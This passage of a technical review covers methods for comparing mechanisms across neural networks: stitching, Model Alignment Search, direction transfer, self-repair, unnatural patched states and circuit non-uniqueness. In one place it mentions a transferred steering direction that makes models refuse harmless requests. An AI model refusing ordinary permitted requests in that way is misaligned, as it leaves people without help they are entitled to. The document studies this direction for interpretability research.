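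Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the activations form separate clusters, so T only has to move each cluster to a place that the later layers associate with the desired class. When they made the random clusters noisier, accuracy fell. The first colour experiment is enough to show that a successful stitch doesn't establish that two networks use the same information. It keeps to the original use of stitching, whereas some of the other experiments train T on a task that the receiving network never learned.

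A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. The bird-song combination was only 15% accurate when the researchers joined the networks near the input, which could mean that the representations were incompatible or that training didn't find a good enough T.

Stitching is probably a stricter test for language models on ordinary text than for image classifiers with ten classes, because the activations have to support predictions about many thousands of possible tokens. But success still shows only that the second model can use the first model's activations. The first model may use them differently.

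In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) change the inputs used to train T. They start from random noise and adjust it until network A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They then train T to make the combined network respond to the altered noise as B does, and test the combined network on real images. The stitch still works if both networks ignore the same features of the input, because B then responds to the noise as it does to the image. If B relies on a feature that A ignores, its output for the noise is different, so T learns a translation that fails on real images.

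Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned to classify images from a single coloured pixel. Under standard stitching, its deep layers appeared very similar to a normal network's, even when T was trained to match B's activations instead of the correct labels. With the altered inputs, agreement quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random initialisation remained much more similar. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they note that no independent measure of the true similarity between networks exists.

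### Exchanging information in both directions

Grant also objects that stitching from A to B doesn't show whether A could use B's activations, and that the stitch can rely on information that A carries but doesn't use. Suppose A's activation is (s, u) and A's later layers read only s. T can still pass u to B, so the stitch will succeed even if B needs u.

Model Alignment Search (MAS), Grant's alternative, learns one invertible matrix for each model, a rotation combined with a change of scale. The matrix should put the information of interest into the first d numbers of the transformed activation and everything else into the remaining ones. An intervention from A to B works as follows:

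1. Save an activation from A on one input and from B on another.
2. Transform each activation with its own model's matrix.
3. Replace the first d numbers of B's transformed activation with A's.
4. Undo B's transformation, put the result back into B, and let B continue.

This is an interchange intervention between models. Grant freezes the models' weights and trains both matrices together on swaps from A to B, B to A, A to A and B to B. The swaps within a model discourage the matrices from relying on information that the model ignores, although Grant acknowledges that they don't guarantee its removal. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in the direction with the lowest accuracy. The correct output for a swap is what the model should produce if only the exchanged information had changed.

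P and R show why the different inputs and the worst direction matter. On the same input, either model can use the other's m perfectly. When m comes from an input with a larger a, P's output rises to match, whichever model supplied m. R uses m only as a switch, so its output doesn't change, and rescaling m can't fix this. A test that only moved m from R to P would miss the difference.

Grant mostly tested MAS on small networks that count items. In the main task, a network reads 1 to 20 item tokens followed by a trigger, then must produce one response token for each item. If A has seen five items and B has seen two, replacing B's count with A's should make B produce five responses. The replacement is successful only if every predictable token is right.

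Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry one hidden state from each token to the next. MAS could exchange the count between GRUs trained from different random starts. It also worked on their input embeddings, even though the RSA similarity between these was fairly low. The RSA score was low partly because it used rank correlation. An ordinary correlation between the same tables was close to 1.

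The hidden states of GRUs and transformers were fairly similar by RSA and CKA but scored low on MAS. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recount the items at every step instead of carrying a running total, so changing the hidden state at one position doesn't affect the rest of the response the way it does in a GRU. Both kinds of network can have activations that vary with the count, but only the GRU depends on those activations to remember the count.

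Grant also compared MAS with stitching on pairs of GRUs. A stitch limited to two dimensions was almost perfect, while MAS needed about four to work well. The stitch replaces B's whole activation, so it needs only one activation that produces each response. MAS has to insert the count into B's activation while leaving the rest of it unchanged.

In another experiment, GRUs learned to respond with the count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant could find and change the count within each network, but exchanges between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. The networks therefore seem to encode numbers differently, or at least in ways that rotation and scaling can't align. A counting network's count was easier to exchange with an arithmetic network's number of remaining operations than with its running total. Some of this difference came from the range of the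 numbers, because restricting the running total to 1–10 raised its score considerably.

Grant's test on language models is less conclusive. He fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on toxic or non-toxic text and exchanged activations between them during text generation. Models trained on toxic text were more compatible with each other than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models were no more compatible with each other than with toxic ones. Training on the same kind of text therefore didn't always make models more compatible.

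A simpler explanation may be that toxic text is easier to predict. After each swap, the receiving model also read the rest of the source model's text, which could have helped it predict the next tokens. Pairs of toxic models would then score highest, and any pair with a non-toxic model would score lower because Grant reports each pair's worst direction. Comparing each score with the accuracy on the same text without a swap would help rule out this explanation.

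### Transferring directions between language models

Several studies transfer a single residual-stream direction between models instead of a whole activation. Researchers can use such a direction as a probe to measure whether a concept is present, or add it to the activations to steer the model. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

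In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied which texts a map has to learn from, using 11 models from five families. Adding one of the directions they transferred makes a model refuse harmless requests. They used another to score possible answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table shows each transferred direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

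| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |

Random directions produced at most 1% of the refusal effect. Such controls are important because in a study by Syed, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, random directions changed behaviour about as much as a transferred one did.

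They explain the pattern mathematically. Let c be the share of a direction's length that the map's training texts cover, from 0 to 1. If the two models' activations have a linear relationship on these texts and on the prompts that define the direction, then the expected angle θ between the transferred direction and the receiving model's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions covered the refusal direction with c = 0.88 on average, which allows an angle of about 28 degrees even if κ = 1. Adding task prompts raised c to 0.995, which lowers that limit to about 6 degrees. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the map learned from the wrong texts.

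Armstrong and colleagues interpret the refusal result as evidence that the models have corresponding mechanisms, but the 102% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They fitted the map to both models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it could learn where each group's activations lie in the receiving model. A source that merely assigned the two groups to random clusters, like the noise in Smith and colleagues' experiment, would probably do about as well. The 54% is more informative because they fitted that map only to activations on ordinary questions.

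Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this problem by fitting their maps on neutral text. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while transferred steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that models agree more on what their activations indicate than on what effects those activations have. But nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by their preset criteria. The receiving models' own probes were also nearly perfect, which makes small losses harder to see. On a scale that corrects for this, probes transferred better in only nine of the 12 comparisons.

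In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, averaged over many contexts. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's directions to another's, then tested it on 300 other words. Steering the second model with a rotated direction also changed the probabilities of unrelated words, and those changes correlated at 0.72–0.78 with the changes produced by that model's own direction.

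Transfer between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text was much weaker, at 20–23% of the receiving model's own effect. Some vision models trained without labels had activations that aligned with those of language models, but their directions defined by output did not align, so here too activations matched without matching effects.

A successful transfer with good controls shows that the second model responds to the translated direction much as it responds to its own. It doesn't show that the two models produce that direction in the same way, because steering adds it directly and bypasses the components that would normally write it. Suppose one network adds numbers with the clock algorithm and another with the pizza algorithm. A direction meaning "the answer is 2", taken from just before the output, could transfer perfectly between them. Researchers would have to intervene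 earlier to tell the algorithms apart, for example by isolating one circle.

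## What interventions leave undecided

Intervening earlier in a network can distinguish models that stitching and transferred directions can't, but interventions have problems of their own. Some make models that work alike look different, and others hide differences in how the models work.

### When other components make up for the damage

If ablating a head barely lowers the logit of the right answer, the head may have been unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw self-repair with the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also reports it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family.

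Researchers compared two measures on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because damage can spread. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

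Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and ablating a head sometimes raised the right answer's logit.

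Self-repair can make two similar models look different. Suppose the same head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit in models A and B, but when the head is ablated, later components restore 0.4 in A and nothing in B. The ablation then lowers the logit by 0.1 in A and by 0.5 in B, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would list the head only for B. Measuring direct effects as well would show that the head contributes equally in both models and that the difference is in how later components respond to the ablation.

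Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often tolerate self-repair, because a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, a few components matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually partial. They add that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, which most circuit studies use. In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Mover Heads changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these heads together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

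To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again with the main heads already removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method doesn't just pick heads that react to any damage. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure based on single heads in the intact model.

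Not all researchers agree that backups are dormant before an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many components that seem to switch on after an ablation were working against the ablated component all along, so removing that component also removes the opposition to it. In an invented example, a head adds 1 to a logit. In model A, a later counterweight always subtracts 70% of what the head adds. In model B, a backup adds 0.7, but only when the head's contribution is gone.

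| Share of the head's output kept | Combined contribution in A | Combined contribution in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.3 | 1 |
| Half | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.7 |

Fully ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3 in both model A and model B, and the head's direct effect is 1 in both. Halving the head's output lowers the logit by 0.15 in A and by 0.5 in B, so a partial ablation distinguishes the two models.

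Ahmad and colleagues ran graded interventions of this kind on four instruction-tuned models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, and in reverse. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the change could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification were also counterweights. The researchers chose the 81 neurons and directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ for other components.

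Components also often oppose each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. This pattern can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it.

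### States the model never enters

An intervention can give a model activations that no input would produce. Part of what looks like self-repair comes from this. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If r is the old size divided by the new size, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head in the last layer

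change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. Because the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling explains 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they checked. Researchers can limit the rescaling by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching.

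Patching in activations from real inputs can still put a model in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention take activations outside their natural range. For example, if a researcher replaces the Colosseum's city with the Louvre's but leaves the country unchanged, the model has to process a landmark in Paris, Italy. The paper calls such a departure harmless or pernicious depending on how the rest of the network responds. The main worry is that a patch will trigger a computation that never happens in normal runs.

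*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the mean and covariance of each component's normal activations and flags any patched activation that lies too far from the mean, with distance scaled by the covariance. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise. The flag is a useful warning, but the classification is too simple, because an unusual patch can have a large effect for the right reason. The distance cut-off also has to suit the number of dimensions. The default is 2, but a typical draw from a 100-dimensional Gaussian is about 10 units from the mean.

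*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several other controls. Researchers can take replacement values from real inputs, choose values that distort the model as little as possible, or use a generative model of normal activations to move a patched activation back into the natural range. The paper also provides cases where the pernicious interventions are already known, so researchers can measure how well a detector works. It also describes an unresolved dispute between Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching a few directions can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues, who dispute how often this happens.

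Interventions that use only natural values can miss differences between models, as the toy models R and Q show. R's output depends on whether m is positive, while Q's doesn't depend on m at all. Swapping in any natural value of m leaves both outputs unchanged, and only an unnatural value, such as 0, distinguishes the models. Whether R and Q share a mechanism depends on whether we care about what would happen in states that never occur.

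### Many explanations of one network

Even if every intervention is natural and nothing repairs itself, more than one explanation of a network might pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many do in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

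They first looked for circuits by testing every subset of the network's neurons and connections with the rest deleted, and found 85 that still got every answer right. For each circuit, they counted the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers then started from two such algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions as each algorithm's intermediate values should. They found 159 placements of these values with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

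As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

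Some of this variety comes from lenient criteria. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, even if the full network didn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component, but they doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. They also discuss the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That view is reasonable for steering one model but less helpful for comparing two, because two researchers could study identical copies of the XOR network and report different algorithms.

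Matched interventions avoid part of this problem. They compare the models' responses directly, so researchers don't have to choose one explanation for each model first. They still have to decide where to intervene, and that choice may not be unique either.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found this in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to all the earlier tokens. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly it writes a token into that state. The researchers identified "specialist" heads, whose gates respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text but not to the other kinds of token tested, such as line breaks. They also listed the heads with the highest activations. In the larger model, only 13 of these 254 heads were specialists, which is about what chance would give, because specialists make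 up about 5% of all heads.

They then silenced the heads on each list and measured how much more this worsened the model's predictions than silencing the same number of random heads. The figures are in nats, a unit of prediction loss, and a negative figure means that silencing the random heads worsened predictions more.

| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | Highest activations | Only on the specialist list | Only on the activation list |
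| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Every row has a clearly positive figure in at least one of the last two columns, so the few shared heads don't account for everything. The last row is the only one where each list contains important heads that the other lacks. Even there, silencing the heads shows that the model needs them, but it doesn't show that either list can do the job alone. The two lists could be parts of one larger circuit, whereas each of the 85 XOR circuits worked by itself. The Mamba-2 results are therefore better evidence that a single search can miss much of a mechanism than that the model has rival mechanisms.

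The signal that identified the specialists also mattered little. Disturbing the input to their gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang recommend repeating a search with a different selection rule and then ablating the heads on only one of the two lists, which takes just two extra runs.

### When the translation does the work

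To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often fit a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and then check interchange interventions through it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

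- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem is less surprising if we think of the translation as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the table can map each swap to activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give after that swap.

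Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice by using small invertible neural networks as translations. Pythia-410M starts to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer translation, an algorithm for the task had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every checkpoint, including the one before training. The algorithm also matched two smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. A researcher using this test could conclude that a trained model and an untrained one share an algorithm, much as a stitching layer can make unrelated networks seem compatible.

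Flexible translations didn't always succeed. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every translation the researchers tried. They think the translations were too small.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, these came close to a perfect score only after full training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. In the network that compared vectors, linear translations did much worse in the third layer, while flexible ones still scored almost perfectly. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the linear translations missed a mechanism that was there or the flexible ones created the appearance of one.

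Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, and never fully settled it. Some of their controls also apply here, such as fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained network and measuring how complex a translation has to be. Simpler translations worked as Pythia's training went on, so the complexity needed is informative even when a perfect score isn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a suitable translation from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs, so testing translations on new names and sentence templates should catch some of the bad ones. An ordinary held-out test isn't enough, since untrained models got high scores on held-out examples.

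### Interventions nobody has tried

Two models can respond the same way to every intervention a researcher has run and still respond differently to the next one. In Llama 3.2 3B, the 700 attention heads and MLP blocks can be removed singly, in 244,650 pairs, or in about 57 million groups of three. Suppose two heads in model A can each supply the answer, while in model B both heads are idle and a different component supplies it. Removing either head alone changes neither model's answer, but removing both changes A's. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that such cases can occur in trained models.

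Random sampling can estimate how often two models disagree, but only on the kind of intervention sampled. A sample of single ablations, however large, can't estimate how often the models disagree when two components are ablated together.

The choice of inputs also matters. In the larger Mamba-2 model, the heads that were only on the activation list seemed irrelevant at the start of a text but were important for predicting line breaks. A comparison that used only the start of each text would have missed their importance.

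A stronger test is to predict the results of a new kind of intervention before running it. Ahmad and colleagues did a modest version of this by fitting straight lines to the responses at three strengths of intervention and using them to predict the responses at two strengths in between. The R² was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond the natural range the responses levelled off, so they claim a linear relationship only within that range. A claim that two models share a mechanism could likewise state the range in which it holds.

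### Comparing two models without explaining either

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an explanation without identifying it. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The definition compares whole sets of implementations, so it doesn't matter that a single network can fit many explanations. They also define a distance between two explanations, which is the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

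Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. In each model, find components that barely affect the task, and alter them to create variants that should work in the same way.
2. Take two variants of model A and one of model B. Check whether the first A variant is at least as close to the other A variant as it is to the B variant. Closeness here means how well a linear map can predict one variant's activations from the other's, in both directions.
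3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed.
4. Repeat n times, and let s be the number of checks in which a model was closer to its own variant.
5. Calculate congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models are equivalent, each of the 2n checks is like a coin toss, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Among the 600 transformers built to recognise permutations, congruity was high between models that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore reflected both the exact procedure and the broader approach.

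For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuits that earlier studies had found. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia, which fits the earlier finding that the families use different circuits. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. A task that both families solve in the same way would be a useful control.

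A third experiment compared predicting the next token with naming a word's part of speech in GPT-2. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on syntax. The overall score is slightly higher than the 0.43 for the sorting procedures, even though the sorting procedures seem much more alike than these two tasks do, so scores from different settings probably aren't comparable.

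Sun and Toneva also prove that, under certain assumptions, similar activations limit how different two explanations can be:

distance between explanations ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + difference in activations + error terms

An explanation's spread is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. Very different models can implement a vague explanation, so its spread is large, and we can then learn little from similar activations about whether two models share a mechanism.

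The proposal deals with non-uniqueness better than a comparison of two chosen circuits does, and its linear maps limit the problem of flexible translations. Self-repair is still a problem because a researcher who ablates components one at a time to find the unimportant ones will include dormant backups. Altering a backup creates a variant that behaves normally until someone removes the main heads. The score also compares activations instead of responses to matched interventions, so it may miss differences in how later components use the same activation. The comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia covered only 200 sentences and ten variants of each model.

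### Which level, and which interventions

According to Sun and Toneva, the level at which congruity compares explanations depends entirely on the interventions that create the variants. The same is true of other causal comparisons, including the one between the clock and pizza algorithms. As a simple case based on their sorting procedures, suppose one model sorts the ten numbers in ascending order and checks for 1 to 10, while another sorts them in descending order and checks for 10 to 1.

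If we give both models a valid permutation and then replace the whole sorted list with the one from an invalid input, both change their output from yes to no, which supports the claim that both sort the numbers and then check the result. If we instead replace only the first number in the list with 10, the ascending model outputs no because it checks for a 1 there. The descending model still outputs yes because its list already starts with 10.

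Both results are correct because they describe the models at different levels. The models share an algorithm if it is described as "sort, then check", but not if the description includes the sort order. The finer test also puts the ascending model in a state it never normally enters, because an ascending list can't have a 10 before a 2. Someone who allows only states that a model normally enters would need another way to distinguish the models at that level.

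A claim that two models share a mechanism therefore has to specify both the level of description and the class of interventions. For example, another researcher could test the claim that "both models sort the list before checking it, and they respond alike when we swap in whole sorted lists from other inputs." The claim that the models "use the same mechanism" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the result with the 10 refutes it.
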